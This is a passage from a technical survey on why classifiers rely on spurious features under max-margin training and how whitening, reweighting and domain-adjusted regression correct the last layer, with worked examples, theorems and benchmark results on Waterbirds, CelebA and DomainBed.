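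*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) points out, using a dataset of four points, that scale alone does not produce the failure. Each input has only a core coordinate, equal to the label, and a spurious coordinate, equal to +B or −B. If the spurious feature adds b to the score of each majority example, it subtracts b from the score of each minority example, so the core feature has to contribute at least 1 + b to give every example a margin of 1. Using the spurious feature therefore makes the weights larger, however big B is and however few the minority examples are, so the max-margin classifier ignores it. The spurious feature can reduce the size of the weights only if something else lets the classifier get the minority examples right.

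### How the argument developed

The explanation also requires memorization. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan et al., 2020) studies a linear model whose inputs have one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and a large number N of pure noise coordinates. Because N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to w changes that example's score and hardly any other. Each memorized example therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to the squared norm of w.

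In the model of Sagawa and colleagues, a classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples. The core feature is noisy enough to give the wrong sign for at least 16% of examples, so a classifier that uses it has to memorize a constant fraction of the training set. If the minority is small enough, the spurious classifier therefore has the smaller norm. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier then gets at least two thirds of some group wrong, provided that p is at least 1 − 1/2001, the spurious feature has very little noise and N is large. Without noise coordinates, a classifier trained with extra weight on the minority groups has a worst-group error below one quarter on similar data.

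Their experiments on real images showed the same effect of model size. They trained networks of different widths on CelebA with the groups weighted equally. The narrowest network could not fit its training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wide networks fitted the training data perfectly and had worst-group test errors above 60%.

This account needs a noisy core feature, which fits Waterbirds badly, since the bird determines the label. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore required a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. They relied on an observation about handwritten digits and small photographs: the more examples a linear classifier has to separate, the larger the weights it needs. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weight vector that separates all the examples using core features alone, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that separates only the minority. Since the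 minority is small, $w_{\text{min}}$ is much shorter. A cheap solution is to let the spurious feature handle the majority and use something like $w_{\text{min}}$ for the rest. With r for the ratio $\|w_{\text{min}}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and the spurious feature at scale 1, they bound its weight by

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\text{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1.$$

At r = 0.04 the spurious weight is at least 0.6, and at r = 0.9 it is at most 0.11. The lower bound is uninformative once r exceeds 1/4. Nagarajan and colleagues treat the growth of the norm as an observed fact and suspect that it comes from the rarer, harder examples that appear in larger samples.

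Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, combined a perfect core feature with explicit scale and explicit noise. Their inputs are

$$x=(B s,\ y,\ \delta),$$

where the spurious feature s equals the label with probability p, B is its scale and δ is standard normal noise. With 1,000 examples, 300 coordinates, B = 10 and p = 0.9, they trained a linear model for 50,000 passes over the data. The training loss fell to about $10^{-9}$, but on new data the model classified about 90% of majority examples correctly and only about 30% of minority examples.

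Their theorem covers training sets where the minority is below 10%. If the noise has enough coordinates and B is large enough, then with probability close to 1 the spurious feature contributes more to the max-margin score than the core feature does. The classifier then does no better than chance on new minority examples. The proof builds a competing classifier by summing the noise vectors of the minority examples, each multiplied by its label. This raises the margins of those examples in proportion to the number of coordinates d, while its effect on the other examples grows only like √d.

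The noise coordinates must outnumber the minority examples by a logarithmic factor, but they need not outnumber all the training examples. The failure can therefore occur in a model with fewer parameters than training examples, a case that earlier explanations based on overparameterization did not cover.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with p = 0.9. The core feature equals the label at scale 1, the spurious feature has scale 5, and each example has a noise vector of squared length 400, nearly orthogonal to all the others. Let a and b be the core and spurious features' contributions to a majority example's score, positive when they favour the correct label. The squared weights are then a² and (b/5)² = b²/25.

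A majority example gets a + b from the two features and a minority example gets a − b. Noise has to supply what is missing from a margin of 1. Raising one example's margin by m through its own noise vector adds m²/400 to the squared norm. The max-margin classifier therefore minimizes

$$a^2+\frac{b^2}{25}+\frac{100\,(1-a+b)^2}{400}+\frac{900\,(1-a-b)^2}{400}.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 7a + 4b = 5 and 4a + 5.08b = 4, so a ≈ 0.48 and b ≈ 0.41. A new majority example scores about 0.89 and a new minority example about 0.07. Training minority examples reach a margin of 1 because their noise contributes the other 0.93, but a new example has different noise and doesn't get that contribution.

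The table compares this solution with others that also fit every training example, and shows how the optimum moves when the data change.

| Classifier | a | b | Squared norm | Score of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only, no noise | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spurious feature and noise | 0 | 0.79 | 0.93 | −0.79 |
| Core feature and noise | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Max-margin: all three | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
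| Max-margin, spurious scale 1 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Max-margin, p = 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.34 | −0.25 |
| Max-margin, 800 majority examples removed | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The classifier that uses only the core feature classifies every group perfectly, but its squared norm is twice that of the max-margin classifier. Reducing the spurious scale from 5 to 1 lowers b from 0.41 to 0.24, but the spurious feature keeps some weight because it lets the classifier rely less on the noise weights for 900 examples. At p = 0.95, the majority share of Waterbirds, a typical new minority example is misclassified.

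The noise weights also add a random term to each new example's score. With 10,000 noise coordinates, this term has a standard deviation of about 0.1. That is roughly the size of the minority score at p = 0.9, so the model misclassifies more than a tenth of new minority examples.

### Weighting examples or removing them

Multiplying the loss on minority examples by 9, so that both groups count equally, has no effect in the max-margin limit, because the constraints of the max-margin problem contain no example weights. Multiplying $e^{-\text{margin}}$ by 9 is the same as lowering the margin by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and that shift becomes negligible as the margins grow.

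Removing majority examples does change the problem, because each removal deletes a constraint. In the worked example, cutting the majority to 100 examples makes the two groups symmetrical, so b falls to zero and the minority score rises from 0.07 to 0.33. Sagawa and colleagues found the same contrast in practice. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with example weights.

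Last-layer retraining often falls outside the separable case, because the retraining examples can be about as numerous as the entries of the representation or more so. Weighting works there, but the usual weights are too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed two classes of Gaussian data with squared loss, letting the number of entries d and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio δ = d/n below 1. With π for the share of the smaller class, the weight that equalizes the two error rates is

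$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

The left-hand term is the conventional weight, the ratio of the class sizes. The rest of the formula corrects for limited data and vanishes when n is much larger than d. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the conventional weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. If the class centres lie two standard deviations from the midpoint, the error with a weight of 7 is 5.5% in both classes. If the larger class is instead cut down to the size of the smaller, the predicted error is 9.1%, because discarding data raises the effective δ to 0.5.

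The formula holds only for δ < 2π. Above that, no finite weight equalizes the errors, and the smaller class keeps the higher error. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images and ResNet-50 representations have 2,048 entries, so counting every entry gives δ = 1.7, far outside the range. When Stromberg and colleagues apply the formula to real networks, they replace the number of entries with an estimated effective dimension. On CelebA, with straight hair as the label, they found that the best weight on the smaller class increased with δ. The theory covers unequal classes but includes no spurious feature. Their framework also allows weights on groups, but they did not analyze that case.

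### Whitening

If scale makes the spurious feature cheap, changing the coordinates should help. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the max-margin problem to show exactly what scale does. Let the covariance matrix of the training representations have eigenvectors U and eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, which are the variances along those directions. Whitening replaces each example x with $z=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top x$, which has unit variance in every direction. With $v=\Lambda^{1/2}U^\top w$, the scores stay the same and the problem becomes

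$$\min_v\ \sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,v\cdot z_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

A given whitened weight incurs a smaller penalty along a direction of high variance. The same penalty appears in logistic regression with L2 regularization, so the argument does not depend on running gradient descent to its limit.

In the worked example, the core and spurious coordinates have variances 1 and 25 and a correlation of 0.8, which gives eigenvalues of about 25.6 and 0.35. The direction with the large eigenvalue is almost the spurious feature. The other direction captures how the core feature differs from the value predicted from the spurious feature, which is the information needed to classify minority examples. The classifier that uses only the core feature has a third of its squared whitened weight along this second direction, but 97% of its penalty comes from that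 third.

Fitting the max-margin classifier to the whitened data removes the division by $\lambda_k$. Holstege and colleagues analyse this for data like those in the worked example, except that the core and spurious features also vary around their means with variance σ². They assume equal numbers of both labels and let the number of noise coordinates q and the number of examples n grow with q/n approaching a constant ψ > 1. Writing ζ = 1 + σ² and ρ = 2p − 1, the contributions converge to

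$$a\to\frac{\zeta-\rho^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2},\qquad b\to\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2}.$$

The scale of the spurious feature no longer matters. For a spread of σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, a is about 0.97 and b is about 0.02, so a typical new minority example scores 0.95, compared with 0.07 under the unwhitened classifier.

The proof uses the fact that when there are more noise coordinates than examples, the whitened training examples are orthogonal and equally long, apart from a small correction for centring. Multiplying each example by its label, adding them up and rescaling gives a vector v for which every margin is exactly 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no shorter vector can achieve even an average margin of 1, so v is the max-margin solution. In the original coordinates, it is the smallest weight vector that reproduces the labels exactly, and its core and spurious weights converge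 to those of a least-squares regression with unlimited data. Whitening therefore restores the insensitivity to scale found in the linear network.

When q + 2 < n and the two features have no spread, a different argument shows that a = 1 and b = 0 exactly. The whitened objective equals the average squared margin, so it penalizes any margin above 1. The core feature alone gives every example a margin of exactly 1, and Puli and colleagues had proved that no other classifier gives all examples the same margin in this setting. Their own remedy was a set of loss functions that decrease until the margin reaches a threshold and then increase. Across vision and language tasks, these losses did as well as or better than two-stage training methods that need more computation.

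Whitening fails when q and n are nearly equal. Some noise directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening magnifies them until the classifier can fit the labels with them. The theorem's limit for the noise weights implies that they add an error with variance

$$\frac{1}{\psi-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2(\zeta-\rho^2)}{\zeta^2-\rho^2}$$

to the score of a new example. In the case above, the standard deviation is about 0.1 with twice as many noise coordinates as examples. With 1,010 noise coordinates for 1,000 examples it is about 1, which is as large as the score. Holstege and colleagues avoid the problem by using a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each eigenvalue of the sample covariance before whitening.

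They then tested whitening on trained networks by refitting the last layer on the training set, with its spurious correlation intact, using logistic regression with balanced classes and a penalty on squared weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with whitening was 13.5 percentage points higher than with no preprocessing and 23.6 points higher than with standardization, which rescales each entry separately and leaves the correlations between entries in place. Whitening also gave a significant gain on CelebA but not on MultiNLI, where the task is to compare two sentences and the spurious feature is a negation word.

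Hill and colleagues found that refitting on equally skewed data does little, so the Waterbirds result shows a second way to improve a last layer, one that needs no group labels. Whitening still helped on Waterbirds when added to last-layer retraining on balanced data, but it made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

The method assumes that the spurious feature has high variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not, which would explain the MultiNLI result. If the core feature had the higher variance, whitening would remove a helpful preference for it. The method also computes one covariance for the pooled training data, whereas domain-adjusted regression whitens each domain separately.

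### Penalized regression

Bombari and Mondelli find related effects of scale in regression with a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple λ of the squared weights to the loss. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by giving the model an input that combines the spurious part of one example with the core part of an unrelated one. They then compute C, the covariance between the model's output and the label of the example that supplied the spurious part, which is zero if the model ignores that part.

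With many coordinates and a comparable number of examples, a formula in which an effective penalty τ replaces λ approximates C. Limited data make τ larger than λ, and with 800 input coordinates and 1,000 examples, τ can be up to five times λ. The bounds on C increase with the largest variance of the spurious feature in any direction and decrease as more of that feature's variance becomes independent of the core feature.

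Suppose the label equals a core variable of variance 1, and a spurious variable has a correlation of 0.8 with it. With τ = 0.1, C rises from 0.02 when the spurious variable has scale 0.2 to 0.11 at scale 1 and 0.14 at scale 5. A very strong penalty brings C back towards zero because it shrinks the entire output.

Bombari and Mondelli also study the random features model, a two-layer network with fixed random weights in its first layer and a trained linear output. They prove that it behaves like linear regression with a penalty that depends on how overparameterized the model is. A wide nonlinear model can therefore rely on a spurious feature for the same reason a penalized linear model does.

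### Label noise

Qiao and Low (2024) show in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that wrong labels shift the balance of memorization towards the spurious feature, even if that feature, unlike the one in *Freeze then Train*, is unrelated to the errors.

Suppose a fraction η of the labels is flipped at random. A classifier that uses the core feature must memorize the ηn flipped examples. A classifier that uses the spurious feature must memorize the minority examples with correct labels and the majority examples with flipped ones. The difference between the two counts is

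$$n\big[(1-p)(1-\eta)+p\,\eta-\eta\big]=n(1-p)(1-2\eta).$$

With 1,000 examples and p = 0.9, the core classifier has 100 fewer examples to memorize if all labels are correct, 80 fewer with 10% noise and 50 fewer with 25% noise. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious classifier has the smaller norm overall when its squared weight on its own feature is below the core classifier's by more than the difference in memorized examples times the average amount that memorizing an example adds to the squared norm. Label noise and a larger p both lower this threshold. In simulations with 1,000 examples and p = 0.99, they saw the spurious classifier's norm fall below the core classifier's as they added noise.

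Several training methods that use domain labels resist memorizing wrong labels, so Qiao and Low expected them to beat ERM on noisy data. These methods beat ERM on a synthetic task with coloured digits, but not consistently on real images. With 10% label noise on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% for ERM and from 87.0% to 58.8% for invariant risk minimization, one of the resistant methods. Qiao and Low suggest that pretraining shortens training and so limits memorization. They also doubt that the spurious feature is always easier to learn, since gender may be harder to recognize than blond hair.

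### How close real last layers come to the limit

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction very slowly, and Nagarajan and colleagues showed that this delay itself causes some reliance on the spurious feature. In their four-point dataset with B = 1, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight. But under the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$, the spurious weight settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.1 for p = 0.9, while the core weight grows roughly like ln t with training time t. The spurious weight is about 0.27 times the core weight at t = 100 and still 0.08 times at t = 1,000,000.

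The minority examples are classified correctly in this small case, so the leftover weight does harm only if the spurious signal becomes stronger at test time. To isolate the effect in neural networks, the researchers duplicated majority images until they outnumbered minority images ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the max-margin problem, but it still made the networks more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

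Hill and colleagues tested whether the max-margin limit explains the success of last-layer retraining. They first hypothesised that the representations of each class might shrink towards their class mean during ERM training, an effect called neural collapse. Majority examples dominate those means, so the last layer would be biased. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so retraining on them might lead gradient descent to a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more fairly. Earlier theory had shown that the max-margin classifier can have the best possible worst-group accuracy under certain conditions on the data.

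The evidence contradicted each step. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the measure of collapse did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and it was similar on training and held-out data. The retrained last layer had not reached the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.29 for the four Waterbirds groups, at most 0.53 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments. Hill and colleagues therefore turned to group balance, which explained the gains.

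## Domain-adjusted regression: keeping the features and correcting the predictor

The max-margin and whitening results concern a single pool of training data that contains the spurious correlation. Often the training data come from several domains instead, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same objects, and the classifier has to work on a new domain, such as sketches. This problem is called domain generalization. Last-layer retraining is not directly available here because it needs labelled examples from a distribution like the one at test time. Rosenfeld and colleagues first measured how much retraining would help if those examples were available, then proposed a way to correct the predictor without them.

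### Letting the last layer see the test domain

The experiment used DomainBed, a benchmark suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz presented in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Each dataset in it consists of several domains. Researchers train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains only.
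2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to the frozen representations of images from all domains, including the test domain.
4. Measure accuracy on test-domain images that the fit did not use.

They call step 3 "cheating" because a real application would have no labelled images from the test domain. The cheating classifier scored about 10 to 15 points higher than the best methods then available, which were carefully regularized versions of ERM. They also trained a whole network on all domains, including the test domain, so that the features could adapt as well. The linear classifier on frozen features usually came close to this network and sometimes beat it, though on a few domains it fell about 5 points short.

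The earlier control, the same fit on features that were only pretrained, did not reliably perform well, so having 2,048 coordinates to fit with does not explain this result. The size of the representation still matters, because the gap between the cheating classifier and ordinary ERM shrank when the researchers passed the representation through a much narrower final layer.

The control's result is specific to the backbones of 2022. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) report that features pretrained on web-scale data have since raised benchmark results dramatically, so pretraining now provides more of what then had to come from fine-tuning.

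Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that a small amount of data from the test domain would be enough to retrain the last layer. Their experiment doesn't test whether a small amount is enough, since DomainBed's default split assigns 80% of each domain to training.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) breaks the error down further by comparing four error rates for one trained network: its error on the training domains, the test-domain error of the best linear classifier fitted to the test domains alone, the test-domain error of the best classifier fitted to training and test domains together, and the network's actual test error. If these were 2%, 6%, 9% and 22%, then 4 points would come from test representations that no linear classifier separates, 3 from the lack of a classifier that suits all the domains, and 13 from the network's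 use of the wrong classifier, which is the part the cheating experiment measures.

Galstyan and colleagues found that the largest component of the error varied with the dataset, the method, the strength of regularization and the length of training. On Camelyon-17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, methods that push the domains towards identical representations made the representations of unseen domains worse. In other experiments, fitting the classifier with basic methods on a fixed representation improved generalization considerably. The finding that ERM's features are good enough therefore holds for many of these benchmarks, but not in general.

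### Domains as distorted views of shared variables

To explain how a predictor can go wrong on good features, Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that every domain e distorts the same underlying variables ε in its own way:

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_0+b_e,\qquad x=A_e\,\varepsilon,\qquad y=\beta^{*}\!\cdot\varepsilon+\eta .$$

Here x is the frozen representation, not the image. The residual ε₀ has mean zero and, without loss of generality, identity covariance. The vector b_e is the mean of the underlying variables in domain e, the matrix A_e is the domain's distortion, and η is noise. For classification, the label is 1 when β*·ε + η ≥ 0, where η follows a logistic distribution.

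The true weights β* are the same in every domain, but a predictor that takes x as input needs weights that undo A_e, and those differ between domains. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study the general case and prove that a classifier trained on the pooled domains is suboptimal when the best classifier changes with the domain. Its accuracy is lower than that of the best classifier with domain information by at most the probability that the two disagree, and by at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by the informed classifier's confidence. If a single classifier is best everywhere, domain information adds nothing. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is the case for the usual image benchmarks, and offer it as the reason plain ERM has been so hard to beat there.

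The cheating experiment partly supports Rosenfeld and colleagues' reading. One linear classifier, with no correction for the domain, performed well on all domains at once, which shows that the features are good but not that domains differ by the distortions in the model. To support the model, they also fitted a separate classifier to each domain and compared the weight vectors before and after correction. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four older datasets, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72. On PACS, whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it rose from 0.78–0.86 to about 0.90. With 2,048 coordinates, though, quite different weight vectors can make nearly the same predictions.

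The correction requires A_e, but the only available information about it is the covariance of x in that domain, Σ_e = A_e A_eᵀ. Rotating ε before applying A_e leaves Σ_e unchanged, so Σ_e alone does not determine A_e. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore assume that A_e has the same right singular vectors in every domain, which excludes rotations that differ between domains.

### The DARE objective

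Domain-adjusted regression (DARE) replaces only the linear predictor. It has four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ_e and covariance Σ_e of the frozen representations in each training domain.
2. Multiply each example by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$, which whitens each domain with its own covariance.
3. Fit one set of weights β to the adjusted examples of all domains, on the condition that the adjusted mean of each domain has no effect on the prediction.
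4. At test time, adjust a new example with a guess $\bar\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which is the average of the training domains' adjustment matrices.

With k classes and logistic loss ℓ, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\min_\beta\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\;y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf{1}\ \text{ for every } e.$$

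The condition deals with the unknown mean of the test domain. If the mean adds the same amount to every class score, the class probabilities stay the same, so it doesn't need to be subtracted. Guessing the test mean instead gave substantially worse accuracy, because the means vary a good deal between domains.

The problem is convex, so its solution does not depend on initialization or a training schedule. In practice, Rosenfeld and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty, and accuracy hardly changes once the penalty's coefficient reaches 1. They also add a small multiple of the identity to each covariance, because many domains have fewer images than the representation has dimensions. The pooled whitening of Holstege and colleagues would not remove differences in scale between domains.

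### A worked example

Let the label be y = ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The input is x = (ε₁, sε₂), where the scale s depends on the domain. The two training domains are equally large, with s = 1 in one and s = 3 in the other.

Least squares on the pooled data gives the second coordinate a weight of (1 + 3)/(1 + 9) = 0.4. The coordinate should contribute ε₂ to the prediction in both domains, but it contributes 0.4ε₂ in the first and 1.2ε₂ in the second, so the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04. Dropping the coordinate gives a squared error of 1 in both domains. Adjustment divides the coordinate by 1 in the first domain and by 3 in the second, so a weight of 1 is correct in both and the error is 0.

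The scale s is unknown at test time. If the guess is g, adjustment predicts (s/g)ε₂ and has an error of (s/g − 1)². The arithmetic mean of the training scales would give g = 2. DARE instead averages the inverse scales, 1 and 1/3, which gives 1/g = 2/3, or g = 1.5.

| Test scale s | Pooled fit | Coordinate dropped | Adjustment, guess 2 | Adjustment, guess 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
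| 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.25 | 5.44 |

With a guess of 2, adjustment does worse than the pooled fit at s = 3 and worse than dropping the coordinate at s = 5. It beats the pooled fit only for scales below about 2.2. The pooled fit's error is (0.4s − 1)² = (s/2.5 − 1)², so at test the pooled fit is equivalent to adjustment with a guess of 2.5. Adjustment removes all of the error in training, where each domain's scale is known, but on a new domain the two methods differ only in the guessed scale.

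Unlabelled images from the test domain would be enough to determine s, which can be calculated from the variance of the second coordinate. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest replacing the guess with the test covariance, without retraining anything. Their error bound for this method requires more samples than the square of the number of coordinates, or about 4.2 million for a ResNet-50 representation. In experiments the method did not outperform existing methods that use unlabelled test data, possibly because the experiments had far fewer samples than the bound requires.

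Covariances also can't reveal a change of sign. If a test domain had −2ε₂ in place of 2ε₂, its covariance would be the same, and the adjusted prediction would be ε₁ − ε₂. The squared error would be 4, compared with 1 for dropping the coordinate. So unlabelled data would not help with a feature that reverses its relation to the label.

### Three theorems

Theorem 5.2 gives the DARE predictor in closed form. After adjustment the variables have identity covariance, so a weight vector β has an excess squared error of ‖β − β*‖². The domain means b_e must not affect the predictions, so β must be perpendicular to every b_e. The solution is the closest such vector to β*, which is $\hat\Pi\beta^*$, where $\hat\Pi$ is the projection onto the space of vectors perpendicular to all the means.

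In the worked example both means are zero, so DARE keeps β* = (1, 1). If ε₂ had a mean of 0 in one domain and 1 in the other, the condition would force its weight to zero, and DARE would return (1, 0). DARE therefore corrects a feature whose scale varies across domains but drops one whose mean varies.

For logistic regression with Gaussian ε, the solution is $\alpha\hat\Pi\beta^*$ with α between 0 and 1. The dropped directions still influence the label and act as extra noise, which shrinks the coefficients by the factor α and makes the predictions less confident. With two classes, this shrinkage does not change the predicted class.

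**The worst case.** Theorem 5.6 concerns an adversary who knows the predictor and the guess, and then chooses the test domain's distortion and mean. Without limits the adversary could make any predictor fail. Rosenfeld and colleagues impose three, in terms of the adjustment error $\Delta=\Sigma_{e'}^{1/2}\bar\Sigma^{-1/2}-I$, which is zero when the guess is exact:

- The test mean has length at most ρ.
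- The adjustment error moves at most a fraction B of the retained part of the predictor into the directions in which the training means varied.
- In the remaining directions, the true weights with the guessed adjustment do better than always predicting zero.

The adversary can otherwise do anything in directions where the training means already varied. Under these limits, the largest excess risk of DARE is

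$$(1+\rho^2)\Big(\|\beta^*\|^2+2B\,\|\hat\Pi\beta^*\|\,\|(I-\hat\Pi)\beta^*\|\Big),$$

and the theorem states that no other predictor has a smaller one.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A predictor that always outputs zero has a worst-case excess risk of (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖², which is exactly DARE's value at B = 0. The proof separates the two only because DARE's risk approaches this value without reaching it. When B > 0, the zero predictor can have a lower worst-case risk than DARE. For example, if β* = (1, 1) with the second coordinate dropped, ρ = 0 and B = 0.5, DARE's worst-case risk is 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, while the zero predictor's is 2. The claim that DARE is the best possible therefore holds only when B = 0 or one of the two parts of β* is zero.

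The third limit also favours predictors that point in the direction of β*, since it restricts the adversary only through the error of the true weights. In the worked example, a test domain may mix the coordinates so strongly that ε₁ alone becomes useless, provided the mixing cancels in the sum ε₁ + ε₂. Such domains make the worst-case error of dropping ε₂ infinite. If the adversary can change only the scale of ε₂, dropping it can be the better choice. With a guess of 2, for example, a test scale of 4.5 is within the limits, because the true weights have an error of 1.56 and predicting zero has an error of 2. Dropping ε₂ has an error of 1, which is lower than both.

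Theorem 5.9 assumes that the distortion and the mean are the same in all domains along some directions and can vary arbitrarily along the others. The best predictor then uses only the constant directions. If the domain means vary randomly in r directions, DARE finds this predictor after r domains, because r random vectors almost surely span all r directions and the condition on the means removes those directions. Most invariant predictors need r + 1 domains.

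For fewer than r domains, Rosenfeld and colleagues bound the excess risk by a term proportional to

$$\frac{\|\Sigma_b\|}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{r_{\text{eff}}}{E}},$$

plus a term for the probability of failure. Here E is the number of domains, Σ_b the covariance of the means, ξ the smallest gap between its consecutive eigenvalues, and r_eff the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest. They present this as the first guarantee of gradual convergence, where earlier analyses had only a threshold.

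The bound does not become small before the threshold. Suppose the means vary in three directions, with variances 3, 2 and 1, and a fourth direction is constant. Then ‖Σ_b‖ = 3, ξ = 1 and r_eff = 2, so after two domains the expression equals 3. The proof derives this expression as an upper bound on the distance between two projections, which can never exceed 1, so a value of 3 is uninformative. In general, the largest eigenvalue is at least r times the smallest gap, so the expression stays above √r while E is below r. DARE may well improve gradually, for instance because the first few domains reveal the directions of greatest variation, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

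The threshold is also far from being met in practice. A dataset with four domains leaves three for training, so the condition on the means can remove at most three of the 2,048 directions.

### Adjusting a feature or discarding it

Most earlier theory instead sought the part of the representation whose relation to the label is constant and discarded the rest. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in all training domains. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) finds invariant features more directly, by comparing the covariance of the examples of one class across domains. It subtracts one domain's covariance from another's, and the directions in which the difference is zero are the invariant ones. The method then projects the data onto these directions and trains with ERM. In the worked example, the difference would be zero for the first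 coordinate and 8 for the second, so the method would discard the second.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses images of cows and camels to show how discarding a feature can reduce accuracy. In one training domain, 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground, grass for cows and sand for camels, and in another, 70% do. An invariant predictor ignores the ground because its reliability varies. That is the right choice if every animal in the test domain stands on the wrong ground, but it can lower accuracy whenever more than half stand on the usual one. The paper's estimator penalizes each variable's weight in proportion to how much including that variable changes the fit between domains. As the penalty grows, the solution moves gradually from the pooled fit to the invariant one.

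DARE handles one kind of variation badly, as an example with the same numbers shows. Let the core feature c equal the label, and let the spurious feature agree with it with a majority share p of 0.95 in one domain and 0.70 in the other. Weights of (1, 0) on the two features predict perfectly in every domain, and ordinary pooled regression finds them. However, the correlation between the features is 0.9 in the first domain and 0.4 in the second, and whitening removes both correlations. In the whitened coordinates, the correct weights are about (0.85, 0.53) in the first domain and (0.98, 0.20) in the second, so the adjustment has made an invariant relation vary. Fitting one set of weights and applying the averaged adjustment gives weights of about 1.11 and −0.10 on the original features. The error is small here, but the example violates the assumption of a shared β*. DARE models domains that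 rescale or shift a useful feature, whereas in Waterbirds and similar datasets the correlation between background and label changes.

### Accuracy on frozen features

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared DARE with other ways to fit a linear classifier on the same ERM features, without access to the test domain. GroupDRO here treats each training domain as a group. Reweighted ERM gives every training domain the same total weight. The table shows accuracy averaged over the domains of each dataset. Office-Home shows everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, and DomainNet has six domains and many more images.

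| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 40.2% | 42.4% |

DARE has the highest accuracy on all four domains of Office-Home, beating the next best method by 1.5 to 2.2 points. On VLCS, it does better than ERM on domain S (74.3% against 71.9%) but worse on L (62.5% against 66.1%) and V (75.5% against 76.1%). Whitening increased the similarity between the domains' separate classifiers most on VLCS, so greater similarity did not lead to greater accuracy.

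These gains over ERM are at most about 3 points per dataset, compared with 10 to 15 points for the cheating classifier. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different baselines, but most of the possible improvement from changing the last layer has not been achieved. Much of the difficulty is evidently in predicting how a new domain will differ.

Both parts of the method contribute to its accuracy, which fell in almost all cases without the whitening and also fell without the condition on the means. The guess at the test adjustment was fairly accurate. Its normalized squared error was below 0.1 on eleven of the twelve domains in Office-Home, PACS and VLCS, and 0.22 on the twelfth, the sketches in PACS.

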